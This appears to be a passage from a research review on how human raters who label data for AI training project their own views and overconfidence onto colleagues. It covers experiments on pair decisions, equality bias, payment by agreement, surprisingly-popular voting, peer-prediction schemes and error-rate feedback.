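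In a third experiment, 222 students read about the Stanford sign study, and 97 others estimated the share of blue chips in an urn. After one blue chip, three quarters of the urn group still estimated 50%, so they gave that observation too little weight. The group was also too cautious after 20 blue chips in a row. Its average estimate was 84%, while the rule gives 95%.

People were even more cautious about other students. After reading that all 20 randomly chosen students had agreed to wear the sign, those who would have worn it estimated that 67% of all students would, and those who would have refused estimated 52%. With that much evidence about others, a person's own choice should change the estimate by less than 5 points, but the two groups' estimates differed by 15.

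Krueger and Clement conclude that people who seem to follow Dawes's rule do so by accident. These people give too little weight to single observations in general but a lot to themselves, and the two errors partly cancel out when there is no other evidence.

This is good evidence that people give themselves more weight than they give a stranger, though some of the extra weight may be reasonable. A student knows how strongly she agrees that criticism hurts her, but she sees only that the other person clicked "agree" or "disagree". In the sign experiment, students may also have doubted that 20 people in a row would agree to something so embarrassing. If 67% of students would wear the sign, all 20 would agree only about three times in 10,000.

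Unusual people projected as much as typical ones, which is harder to excuse. In the first experiment, there was practically no correlation (0.003) between how well a student's own answers matched the majority's and how much she projected. If raters behave the same way, those who are unusually good or bad at the work would rely on their view of themselves as heavily as average raters do, even though it is a worse guide to their colleagues.

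Dawes's defence is strongest for a rater who labels alone and knows nothing about his colleagues, because he has little evidence about their judgments besides his own. It is weaker for a rater who has seen many of his colleagues' labels and still relies mainly on his own judgments to predict theirs.

### Separating bias from beliefs about difficulty

To show that overconfidence distorts beliefs about others, an experiment has to give randomly chosen people news about their own scores that tells them nothing about how hard the task is. Krueger and Clement mention two studies that came close. In one, patients whose kidney transplants had worked estimated a higher success rate for transplants than patients whose transplants had failed. In the other, people still projected after getting arbitrary feedback on a problem-solving task. But the outcome of a patient's own transplant is real evidence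 about the success rate, and someone who hears that he did badly can reasonably conclude that the problems were hard.

Error-rate feedback has the same problem. Suppose the developer tells the rater who put himself at 68% and his colleagues at 74% that he was right on 60% of items. He now knows S + L exactly, without noise, so he should attribute half of the 20-point surprise to S. He lowers his estimate of himself by 8 points, to 60%, and his estimate of his colleagues by 4, to 70%. Even an unbiased rater would lower his estimate of his colleagues, though a researcher might take that change as proof of projection bias.

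One solution is to tell raters that the average accuracy on the batch was 60% before giving them their own error rates. If they believe the average, learning their own error rates shouldn't change their beliefs about their colleagues, so any change would suggest bias.

Another solution is to tell a rater only how he compares with others. If the same rater learns that he is 10 points below average, the model implies that, if he reasons soundly, he should lower his estimate of himself from 68% to 66% but raise his estimate of his colleagues from 74% to 76%. He now has reason to think the batch felt so hard because he is worse at it than he thought, so it was probably easier for everyone else. A biased rater who kept averaging his self-estimate with his prior of 80% would instead lower his estimate of his colleagues to 73%.

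Researchers could randomly vary what raters learn about where they stand, without lying, by comparing each rater with a small, randomly chosen group of colleagues. Some groups would be stronger than others by chance, so equally accurate raters would get different news.

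## Pairs who had to weigh each other's judgements

The students in Moore and Healy's quizzes estimated the scores of people whose answers they never saw. Raters who discuss items or see a colleague's labels have more information about each other, but they also have to decide whose judgement to follow when they disagree. Psychologists have studied such decisions with a simple visual task.

### When a pair beats its better member

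Two people sit at separate screens and see two brief displays, each with six striped patches in a ring. In one display, one of the patches has slightly higher contrast. Each person privately decides which display contained that patch, and then they see each other's answers. If they disagree, they talk until they settle on a joint answer. The computer then shows whether each person and the pair were right.

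Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, describe their first experiments with this task, from 2010. When the two members of a pair were about equally good, their joint decisions were more accurate than the better member's own. When one was much worse than the other, the pair was no more accurate than its better member.

They explain this with a model of what people tell each other. A person's impression of the display has a strength and a certain amount of noise, and his confidence is the strength divided by the noise. Partners share their confidence but not the two parts separately, and they go with whoever is more confident. If s₁ and s₂ are the members' sensitivities (how well each detects small differences in contrast), the model gives

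sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

An ideal pair, which knew how noisy each member's impressions were, would have a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²). If the two members are equally sensitive, both formulas give 1.41 times the sensitivity of one person. If the second member is only 30% as sensitive as the first, the ideal pair is still 4% better than the first member alone, but the pair that shares confidence is 8% worse. In the model, a pair that shares confidence does worse than its stronger member alone whenever the weaker member is less than about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one.

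The formula also does fairly well on data from *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* (2018), which tested 34 pairs of teenagers. The weaker member was on average 70% as sensitive as the stronger one in the younger pairs and 76% in the older pairs. From these ratios, the formula predicts that the younger pairs would beat their better members by 20%, and they beat them by 13%. It predicts 24% for the older pairs, who managed 25%.

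In their 2012 article, Bahrami and colleagues kept the members of each pair unequal throughout the experiment by secretly adding visual noise to the screen of whichever member had done worse in a preliminary test. Fifteen pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better member, even though they learned after each of 128 trials who had been right. Another fifteen pairs, who couldn't talk but saw each other's confidence on a five-point scale, did no worse than their better member. But when both members saw equally clear displays, pairs who only talked gained the most, and adding the scale reduced their gain.

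Confidence can also mislead two equally good partners. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026), pairs keep relying on confidence even when the more confident answer tends to be wrong, and they then do worse together than alone. Two raters working together could have this problem when a fluent answer contains a hidden error, because the rater who missed the error may be the more confident one.

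### Equal weight for unequal partners

In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues measured how much weight people in Denmark, Iran and China gave their partners' judgements. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men took part in pairs and completed 256 trials.

For each man, Mahmoodi and colleagues estimated γ, the weight he gave his partner's opinion when they disagreed, and compared it with the γ an optimal decision-maker would have used in his place. This weight works like a multiplier on the partner's confidence. Suppose a man's confidence is 2 and his partner's is 3. With a γ of 1, he compares 2 with 3 and adopts his partner's answer. With a γ of 0.5, he compares 2 with 1.5 and keeps his own. A man should therefore use a γ below 1 if he is better at the task than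 his partner, and above 1 if he is worse.

The men gave their own and their partners' judgements nearly equal weight, however far apart they were in ability. The better member of a pair gave his partner too much weight, and the worse member gave his partner too little. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this equality bias and found it in all four of their experiments. It persisted when they showed partners the difference in their scores, secretly made the task harder for one of them, or paid them for joint accuracy.

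This seems to conflict with research on advice. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, calls it a robust finding that people give advice too little weight, even when the adviser is at least as good as they are. The worse member of a pair also gave their partner's judgement too little weight. Only the better member behaved differently, perhaps because people who take advice make the decision alone, while partners share it.

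How well pairs decide together also seems to depend on whether they first decide privately. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* reports experiments in which the same pairs sometimes decided privately before talking and sometimes went straight to a joint decision. Pairs that had gained nothing from working together after private decisions did better when they decided jointly from the start, as did pairs in which one member had a noisier display.

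This is relevant to UK AISI's question of whether raters should discuss their preferences before recording them. It suggests that discussion could help when raters differ a lot in accuracy. But two raters who talk first produce a single judgement, so the developer can no longer learn anything from how often they agree.

### Why equal weight need not mean equal belief

Giving way doesn't show that these men thought their partners were as accurate as they were, because a man can know that his partner is worse and still give way half the time. Suppose he is right on 80% of trials and his partner on 65%, their errors are independent, and he knows both figures. They will disagree on 41% of trials, and he will be right in 68% of those disagreements. If he always insists on his own answer, the pair is right on 80% of trials. If he politely lets his partner decide every second disagreement, the pair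 is right on only 72.5%, even though he has no false belief about their accuracy.

*Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) suggests that people may weigh their own and others' judgements equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for the result. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people may feel obliged to treat others as equals, or that the weaker partner may want to contribute. Partners may also adjust the confidence they express until they sound about equally sure, which *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* calls confidence matching. If they then follow the more confident answer, each partner's answer will be chosen in about half of their disagreements, whatever they think of each other.

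In Mahmoodi's study, showing the men their scores did not reduce the bias, which suggests they were not simply mistaken about each other's accuracy. Paying them for joint accuracy did not reduce it either. That is some evidence against politeness alone, though the men may have valued an easy relationship with their partner more than the money. On balance, equality bias is better evidence of how people act in a disagreement than of what they believe about others.

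In *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, Hertz, Kelly and colleagues (2016) gave men a nasal spray of either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo and analysed 43 pairs. With oxytocin, the more accurate member of a pair changed his mind less often in disagreements, and the less accurate member was more willing to follow his partner. In an earlier study, testosterone made both members less willing to change their minds, and joint accuracy fell. Hertz and colleagues think oxytocin may have made the men more attentive to how well each of them was doing. If so, the men on the placebo had evidence about each other's accuracy that they weren't fully using.

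Raters might do better than these pairs because they can point to evidence, such as a false sentence in an answer. The pairs saw a display for less than a tenth of a second, so they could offer each other little except their confidence. Bang and Frith report that a well-argued opinion generally sways people more than one merely stated with confidence.

### Preferring one's own look to the crowd's answers

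Other experiments made people choose between their own judgement and everyone else's. Yonah and Kessler (2021), in *They don’t Know Better than I do*, asked 106 people online to watch clouds of moving dots. In each cloud, 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and participants had to name the direction and rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. After each of ten practice trials, they saw how 20 other observers had supposedly answered. (Yonah and Kessler had generated these answers by computer.)

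A correct answer in the final trial was worth $2. Participants could watch the dots or see the 20 answers, but not both. Someone who watches the dots is right about 67% of the time, while the majority of 20 such people is right about 91%. Yet 66% of participants chose to watch the dots. During practice, this group had been much more confident than those who chose the crowd (72% against 55%), but the two groups had been equally accurate, at about 69%. In the final trial, 79% of those who watched the dots were right, compared with 94% of those who saw the crowd's answers.

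Yonah and Kessler repeated this with several changes, each with about 100 new people:

| Version | Chose the dots |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 66% |
| Practice dots moved at random | 45% |
| Crowd of 200 | 52% |
| Advice to another person | 71% |
| Correct answer shown after each practice trial | 68% |

The last version is the most relevant to error-rate feedback. Its participants saw that they had been wrong on about a third of the practice trials and that the majority had been right on all ten, yet they chose the dots over the crowd about as often as before.

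Yonah and Kessler attribute the choice to overconfidence, but this fits only part of their data. In the original version, participants who chose the dots were overconfident by only 3 points, while those who chose the crowd were underconfident by 14. These gaps are approximate, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right and some participants may have rated their guesses at 0%. The safer conclusion is that more confident people relied more on themselves and were no better at the task.

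The choice also doesn't show that they thought the other observers were inaccurate. Someone who believes that he is right 72% of the time, and that each of the 20 others is too, should expect the majority of those others to be right about 97% of the time. Projection should therefore have made the crowd more attractive to confident people. Perhaps they didn't realise how much more accurate a majority is than its members, or they thought the others were less accurate than themselves. Some wrote that they preferred to judge for themselves.

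### How disagreement can reverse the error

A rater who overestimates himself and has never seen a colleague's labels will tend to overestimate her too, because he projects his view of himself onto her. Seeing her labels can lead him to underestimate her instead. If one of two answers is better and the raters disagree about which, exactly one of them is wrong, and a rater who is sure of himself will usually decide that it's her.

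Rearranging the agreement formula shows how far this could go. If a is the accuracy he believes he has, he will infer that hers is

b = (agreement + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

The table uses the earlier example of two raters who are each right on 75% of items and agree on 62.5%. Its figures are hypothetical and based on the assumption that a rater who hasn't seen his colleague's labels thinks she is exactly as accurate as he is.

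| His belief about himself | His belief about her before he sees her labels | Agreement he expects | His belief about her after they agree on 62.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 81% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 66% |

The rater who believes he is right on 90% of items at first overestimates his colleague's accuracy by 15 points, but later underestimates it by 9. He starts with no overplacement and ends up thinking he is 24 points better than someone who is just as good. The underconfident rater in the first row ends up overestimating his colleague instead.

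People seem to use agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Psychology of advisor choice*, another thesis chapter, describes an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which equally accurate advisers differed in how often they agreed with participants. When participants got no feedback, the advisers who agreed more often had more influence. This fits the Bonn quiz, where people were much more willing to accept a stranger's estimate of her score when it matched their own. But people may simply like agreement, and neither experiment tested whether overconfident people mark others down more for disagreeing.

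Shared errors could also hide the effect. If the two raters tend to make the same mistakes, they might agree on 80% of items while each is right on only 75%. The rater who believes he is right on 90% would then put his colleague at 87.5%, overestimating both himself and his colleague.

He could also take the disagreement as a reason to doubt himself. An agreement rate of 62.5% fits a pair in which he is right on 90% of items and she on 66%, but it fits equally well if those accuracies are reversed or if both are right on 75%. He prefers the first explanation only because he started out sure of his own accuracy.

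### When a rater never doubts himself

The economists Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2019), in *Overconfidence and Prejudice*, worked out what such a person would come to believe in the long run. In their model, he is certain of a wrong figure for his own ability but otherwise reasons perfectly from unlimited data. His final error about any other quantity j is

error about j = (C_ji / C_ii) × error about himself

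Here i is his own ability. C_ii is the variance of an open-minded person's estimate of i from the same kind of data, and C_ji is the covariance of that person's estimates of j and i. The ratio is negative if overestimating one quantity usually goes with underestimating the other.

Suppose the rater and a colleague get a joint score that depends on the sum of their abilities. An open-minded person who puts his ability one point too high has to put hers one point too low to explain the same total, so the ratio is −1. If he overestimates himself by 15 points and never budges, he will underestimate her by 15. If he also sees direct evidence about her that is as noisy as the joint score, the ratio is −1/2 and he will underestimate her by 7.5. (An agreement rate isn't a simple sum of abilities, which is why the error in the table was 9 points and not 15.)

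The theorem also covers cases where overconfidence does not distort a rater's beliefs about others. He will judge them correctly if he judges each person separately, using only that person's scores, and nothing ties those scores to his own.

Heidhues and colleagues mainly use the theorem to study prejudice between social groups. In their model, an overconfident person gets less recognition than he thinks he deserves and concludes that society discriminates against his group. He then overrates other members of the group, because he believes they have succeeded despite the same unfairness, and underrates the group's competitors.

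Something similar could happen with gold labels. Suppose a rater is certain that he is right on 90% of items, but the developer tells him that he matched only 75% of the gold labels. He may decide that the gold labels are unfair to people with his views and lower their scores by 15 points. If a colleague who shares his views also scored 75%, he will then think she is right on 90% too. Whether he overrates or underrates her therefore depends on whether he blames the gold labels or her for results he didn't expect.

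In the model, more accurate information about a rater's own performance makes all of his biases worse, so error-rate feedback would backfire. A rater who hears that he got 15 of 20 items right can blame bad luck, but if he hears that he got 1,500 of 2,000 right, he has to blame something else. This assumes that nothing could change his mind about his own ability. If he thought there was even a small chance that he was right on only 75% of items, enough feedback would eventually persuade him, provided he also had some independent evidence that the gold labels were fair.

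## Raters asked to predict other raters' answers

A rater who labels alone has no partner to defer to, so his opinion of other raters normally doesn't affect his labels. A developer can change this by asking him to predict other raters' answers and using his prediction as the label, or by paying him for agreeing with them.

### Using predictions as labels

Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tried the first approach. They recruited 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans online and showed them short political statements, such as a claim that more guns mean less crime. Participants rated from 0 to 1 how clearly each statement fit a given definition of an argument. Their agreement with the statement was not supposed to matter. But for the main experiments, Jakobsen and colleagues chose statements that had received higher ratings from the party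 whose view they expressed in a pilot study with 40 people.

In the first experiment, 1,260 people rated the statements and then guessed the average rating of about 1,000 other participants, half from each party. Each guess was a range, and Jakobsen and colleagues used its midpoint. Half of the participants could win a bonus if the true average fell within their range, and the bonus was larger for narrower ranges. The bonus made no clear difference to the guesses. In the second experiment, another 330 people guessed each party's average separately, and Jakobsen and colleagues used the midpoint of the two guesses.

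The table shows the median answers of Democrats and Republicans, in that order.

| Experiment and statements | Own rating | Gap | Belief about others | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, Democratic | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.02 |
| First, Republican | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Second, Democratic | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Second, Republican | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.01 |

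Jakobsen and colleagues define bias as a systematic difference between the two parties, and by that definition asking for beliefs reduced it every time.

But labels can be inaccurate even when the gap is small. All the median beliefs were between 0.50 and 0.56, and people who answered 0.5 to everything would have no gap. In the first experiment, participants gave the Democratic statements an average rating of about 0.67 but guessed that others would give them about 0.58. Their guesses about the Republican statements were close to the true average, which was itself about 0.5.

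Jakobsen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just choosing the middle of the scale, because in the second experiment their guesses for the two parties went in opposite directions. However, participants also exaggerated how partisan others were. They thought Republicans would rate the Democratic statements lower than Republicans actually did, and they expected the two parties' ratings of the Republican statements to be further apart than they were. Two exaggerated guesses in opposite directions can also average out near the middle.

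Participants' beliefs about others' ratings made better labels than their own ratings only when there were fewer than 19 raters per statement. The beliefs varied less than the ratings, so the average of a few beliefs was more stable. But averaging more beliefs doesn't remove an error that they all share. Most datasets have one to five raters per item, so asking for beliefs could still be useful, especially if the raters come mostly from one group. When Jakobsen and colleagues sampled raters from only one party, beliefs made better labels with up to about 40 raters.

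These results also give a rough estimate of how much people projected. If both parties had the same information about others, then under the projection formula the gap between their beliefs should be w times the gap between their own ratings. In the first experiment, the parties' average ratings differed by 0.10 on the Democratic statements and 0.12 on the Republican ones, while their average beliefs differed by 0.03 on both. This suggests a w of 0.25 to 0.3. In the second experiment, the parties' beliefs did not differ detectably, perhaps because naming each party made people think less about themselves. Raters can apparently set aside much of their own view when asked about others.

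Jakobsen and colleagues didn't measure confidence or accuracy, so we can't tell whether overconfident raters project their own views onto others more. They also didn't train a model on the labels. Participants always gave their own rating first, and their guesses about others might have differed if the researchers had asked only for those.

### Payment by agreement

Suppose a developer pays a rater 10 cents whenever his label matches that of another, randomly chosen rater. The first rater earns the most by reporting the answer he expects the other to choose, even if he disagrees with it.

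Say he is 80% sure that A is better, but B is longer and looks more impressive. He thinks other raters choose A 40% of the time when it is better and 20% of the time when it isn't. The chance that another rater chooses A is then

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36

He can expect 3.6 cents for reporting A and 6.4 cents for reporting B, so he reports B. He would do the same even if he were certain that A is better, because he would still expect only 40% of raters to choose it.

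Now suppose he projects his own view onto others and assumes that they choose A 80% of the time when it is better and 20% of the time when it isn't. The chance becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and he reports A. If the first set of figures was correct, projection has given him a false belief about his colleagues but led him to report his real preference. Correcting an inflated view of others can therefore make a label less honest. A developer might do this directly, by telling raters how often their colleagues fall for length. Error-rate feedback could have the same effect indirectly, because a rater who learns that he makes more mistakes than he thought may also lower his opinion of his colleagues.

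The problem gets worse if other raters reason in the same way, because the longer answer becomes a safer choice as more of them report it. If all raters choose it every time, they always get paid, whereas two honest raters who are each right on 75% of items would agree only 62.5% of the time. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) also point out in *Carrot and Stick* that under simple payment by agreement, people who all give the same fixed answer can earn more than people who report honestly.

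Raters can face this incentive even if their pay doesn't depend on agreement. If a developer screens raters for agreement, as OpenAI has done, a rater who wants to keep the job has a reason to guess what others will say. Paying raters to match gold labels, which Google DeepMind has tried, creates the same incentive if the labels come from a majority of raters.

Payment by agreement can still work under some conditions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove that honest reporting is a rater's best choice if the other raters are honest, nobody has a reason, before judging the items' quality, to expect one to be favoured, and raters are more likely to rank two items in the right order than in the wrong one. A rater who prefers A should then expect others to lean towards A as well, because his own judgement is evidence about theirs.

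In this case, an overconfident rater who also overestimates his colleague expects the two of them to agree more often than they will, but he still earns the most by being honest.

Length breaks the first condition because raters can see it without judging quality. Chen and colleagues call their assumptions the largest limitation of their scheme and give "cheap signals", such as an author's institution, as an example. They suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater to stop raters from coordinating on something arbitrary, like an answer's position. Shuffling would prevent raters from all choosing the first answer, but they could still all choose the longer one. Rephrasing might help more if it made the answers similar in length, though it could also change their quality.

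### The surprisingly popular answer

A developer can also use raters' predictions to correct a majority vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is a big, famous city. PsyPost reports that almost everyone expected others to say yes, but far fewer people did. "No" was therefore the surprisingly popular answer. The method depends on people who know the right answer realising that others will get it wrong. As the podcast Data Skeptic explains, someone who knows about Harrisburg can easily imagine others choosing Philadelphia.

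The same could happen with preference labels. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and B is longer but contains an error. Forty raters notice the error and choose A, while sixty miss it and choose B. Those who choose B expect 85% of raters to agree with them, while those who choose A expect 70% to choose B because they know the error is easy to miss.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual share of raters | 40% | 60% |
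| Average prediction | 21% | 79% |

A loses the vote but gets almost twice as many votes as raters predicted, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

To see how projection affects this, one can rearrange the rule. A is surprisingly popular if

(share who chose A) × (share they expected to choose B) > (share who chose B) × (share they expected to choose A)

In the example, the left side is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 and the right side is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. If the raters who chose A also project their view onto others and expect 85% to agree with them, the left side falls to 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06, and the rule wrongly selects B. Whenever both groups of raters expect the same level of agreement (short of 100%), the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer.

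The effect of projection therefore depends on which raters do it. If the raters who missed the error are sure that everyone agrees with them, the right side gets smaller and A is more likely to win. Equal certainty among the raters who noticed the error cancels out their own advantage. In this example, the rule still selects A as long as the raters who noticed the error expect less than 77.5% of raters to agree with them.

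Telling raters how often their colleagues miss errors could make this method work better, even though it could make raters label less honestly when they are paid for agreeing with each other. But raters shouldn't know so much that they can all predict the exact split on every item, because then no answer would be surprisingly popular.

The rule has worked well on questions with known answers. According to MIT News, Prelec and colleagues tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. It produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

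The method might be harder to apply to preference labels. According to a press release on Nature Asia, people may fit their predictions to their own answers on contested subjects such as politics, which would weaken the method as described above. The groups had 20 to 50 people, according to the same press release, far more than usually label a single item. Asking every rater for a prediction as well as a label would also add to the cost.

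### Rewards and penalties from linked comparisons

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to report honestly when nobody can check their answers. The scheme in *Carrot and Stick* is designed for comparisons and needs only one label from each rater.

Suppose a chatbot has given three answers, A, B and C, to a prompt. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater reports that A is better, he gets a bonus when the second rater prefers C to B and pays an equal penalty when the third prefers C to A. If he reports that B is better, he gets the bonus when the second prefers B to C and pays the penalty when the third prefers A to C.

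As a share of the bonus, his expected payment for reporting A is

P(C beats B) − P(C beats A)

and his expected payment for reporting B is the same amount with the opposite sign. A rater who thinks A is good and B is bad might expect C to beat B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. He then expects to gain 20% of the bonus by reporting A and to lose 20% by reporting B.

If every rater always chose the first answer shown, the bonuses and penalties would cancel out and the raters would earn nothing. This fixes the weakness that Chen and colleagues identified in simple payment by agreement. Raters also don't have to label the same pair, though the developer may need up to six times as many comparisons to link the pairs in this way.

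The scheme relies on a reasonable form of projection. A rater who prefers A to B must expect others to rate A relatively highly and B relatively poorly when they compare each with a third answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this follows if the answers seem equally good in advance, raters are alike, and preferences are consistent in the sense that raters who usually prefer A to B and B to C prefer A to C even more reliably than they prefer A to B or B to C.

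A rater who overestimates how much others agree with him should still report honestly, because his error only makes him expect honesty to earn him more than it will. The scheme can fail when a rater rightly expects others to disagree with him. In an example from Chen and colleagues about ranking phone features, someone who loves new technology might misreport his preferences if his payment depended on two people who care more about price and ease of use.

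It can also fail when a visible feature sways raters. In the example with A and B, suppose that C is intermediate in length and the first rater expects others to prefer longer answers. He might then expect C to beat B 40% of the time and A 60% of the time. He would lose money on average by reporting A, even if he were sure it was better. If all raters followed length, they would agree on a consistent ranking and could earn more than raters who honestly reported imperfect judgements of quality.

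Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. They calculated what each person would have earned if the recorded rankings were honest. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But the researchers had chosen women of similar age and background, partly to fit their assumption that raters are alike. They also didn't pay anyone under the scheme, so the test can't show whether the scheme would make people more honest.

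### Beliefs about the AI system

Raters also have beliefs about the AI system they are helping to train, separate from their beliefs about other raters. These beliefs can affect labels even if nobody asks about them or pays for them.

In an experiment with a driving simulator, researchers told people that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group first saw a video of the car driving well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for mistakes, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle.

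People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would prefer more cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The final analysis included 138 of the 259 participants; most of the others were excluded for failing checks on attention and data quality. It also used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. If the crash video changed which answers people felt confident about, some of the difference could come from this selection. Still, a rater can reasonably reject a risky manoeuvre if he doubts that the car can repeat it safely.

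The researchers also simulated how such beliefs could affect training. A simulated agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and a simulated rater judged its routes using an assumed rate of random moves. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average of 7.9 points if the assumed rate was zero and between 1.7 and 3.5 if that rate was higher. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it earned more with an assumed rate of zero (3.1 points) than with the correct rate (1.5).

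## Experiments that told people how well they had done

Developers who tell raters their error rates hope to correct the raters' views of their own performance. Economists have tested something close to this by giving people a quiz or an IQ test, telling them how they did and asking them to estimate their performance again. These experiments provide fairly good evidence on whether feedback reduces overestimation, but much less on whether it makes people more accurate.

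### An unlucky feeling

Grossman and Owens (2011), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, gave 130 students and staff in Santa Barbara the same two quizzes of ten logic puzzles each. About half estimated their own scores, and the others estimated the score of another, randomly chosen participant.

Participants made an estimate before each quiz, another after it, and a third after receiving a slip of paper showing the true score plus a random error of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. They knew that these five errors were equally likely, so they had no reason to think the slips were unfair.

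The table shows by how many questions the average estimate exceeded the true score, over both quizzes.

| Time of estimate | Own score | Another person's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the quiz | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| After the quiz | 1.14 | −0.23 |
| After the slip | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The slips removed about 40% of the overestimation that remained after the quiz. People still thought they had got about 5.6 questions right on average, when they had got 4.9. They thought their slips were too low by an average of 0.65 questions, though the slips were about right. People who estimated someone else's score thought that person's slip was too high by 0.11 questions, which is close to the truth.

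People seemed to accept good results and blame bad ones on luck, but someone who reasons correctly from an inflated estimate of her score would also feel unlucky. Suppose a participant got 5 right, but after the quiz she thinks there is a 20% chance that she scored 5, 30% for 6, 30% for 7 and 20% for 8, which averages 6.5. Her slip correctly shows 5. Slips are never off by more than 2, so she can rule out 8, but a slip of 5 was equally likely for scores of 5, 6 and 7. Her average estimate falls only to 6.1, and she concludes that her slip was about 1.1 too low.

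For the people whose slips fitted their earlier estimates, this explains nearly all of their belief that the slips were too low. They thought the slips were too low by 0.39 questions, and perfect reasoning from the same starting beliefs would have given 0.43.

In twelve cases, a person had given no chance to any score within two points of the number on the slip. All twelve had estimated too high. Their average score was 3.25, and their average estimate was 6.43. After they saw their slips, their average estimate fell to 4.75, which removed about half of the error. The highest scores still possible given the slips averaged 4.42, so some people still expected a score that their slip had ruled out.

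Grossman and Owens report that, with these twelve included, people blamed luck for 0.65 questions when they should have blamed it for only 0.05. But the 0.05 doesn't fit their own rule, under which someone in this position should settle on the highest score still possible. That rule gives about 0.64. The data therefore show little sign that people twisted the feedback. People mostly started with estimates that were too high, and one imprecise result wasn't enough to bring them down.

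The payment rule was also flawed. Moore and Healy had paid their students by a rule containing the term 2p, where p is the probability a person gave to the true score. Grossman and Owens used 5p instead, so honest reporting no longer earned the most. Someone who was 60% sure of one score and 40% sure of another would earn more on average by reporting 75% and 25%. The experimenters told participants that honesty paid best, and few probably realized that it didn't. The same rule also applied to both groups, so it can't easily explain why only one of them overestimated.

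### Why the estimates of others count against automatic projection

If people automatically projected an inflated view of themselves onto others, those who estimated another person's score should have overestimated it. They had just taken the same kind of quiz and presumably felt about as good about their own answers as the people who estimated their own scores. With the illustrative projection weight of 0.6 used earlier, an overestimate of 1.14 for oneself would become about 0.7 for someone else. The actual figure was −0.23, with a standard error of 0.30, so an effect of that size is very unlikely.

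The data are still compatible with weaker projection, with weights up to about 0.3, including the 0.25 to 0.3 suggested by the experiment in which Democrats and Republicans guessed each other's ratings. The calculation also assumes that people's other information about the quiz was right on average. If they would otherwise have been too pessimistic about strangers, projection could have cancelled out this pessimism.

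The result also fits the earlier explanation that the Bonn onlookers erred because they mostly accepted the quiz-takers' own estimates. In Santa Barbara, nobody saw anyone else's estimate, and the error about others disappeared. Raters may therefore be more likely to misjudge a colleague because the colleague seems confident than because they are confident themselves.

But no participant in Santa Barbara estimated both their own score and someone else's. The most overconfident people might still have given higher estimates for others than the least overconfident people did, as in Bonn, with the two groups' errors cancelling out on average. Grossman and Owens tested whether inflated self-beliefs carry over to beliefs about others on average, not whether the raters with the most inflated self-beliefs think most highly of their colleagues.

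Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain the pattern well either. The quizzes were a little harder than people expected, and the theory predicts that unbiased people will then overestimate others' scores more than their own. These participants did the reverse, which suggests that they started with too high an opinion of their own ability.

### A lesson that didn't carry over

Before the second quiz, participants had already taken a similar one and seen a slip about it. Those who estimated someone else's score learned from this. They overestimated it by 0.88 questions before the first quiz but underestimated it by 0.02 before the second. Among those who estimated their own scores, overestimation before the quiz fell only from 1.57 to 1.18 questions. Their overestimation after the quiz barely changed, from 1.18 for the first quiz to 1.08 for the second.

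Even after receiving feedback, people thought they had got about 5.4 questions right on the first quiz. They expected to get 6.4 right on the second but got 5.2. Grossman and Owens conclude that people used the feedback to revise their estimate of that one score but not their view of their ability. If raters respond the same way, telling them their error rates would be less likely to improve their labels, because it helps only if they apply what they learn about old items to new ones.

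The explanation may be simpler. As in Moore and Healy's experiment, one quiz was a weak guide to the next (this group's averages on the four quizzes ranged from 4.4 to 5.7). In this experiment, the number people saw could also be off by two. An error rate based on hundreds of similar labels would be a better guide.

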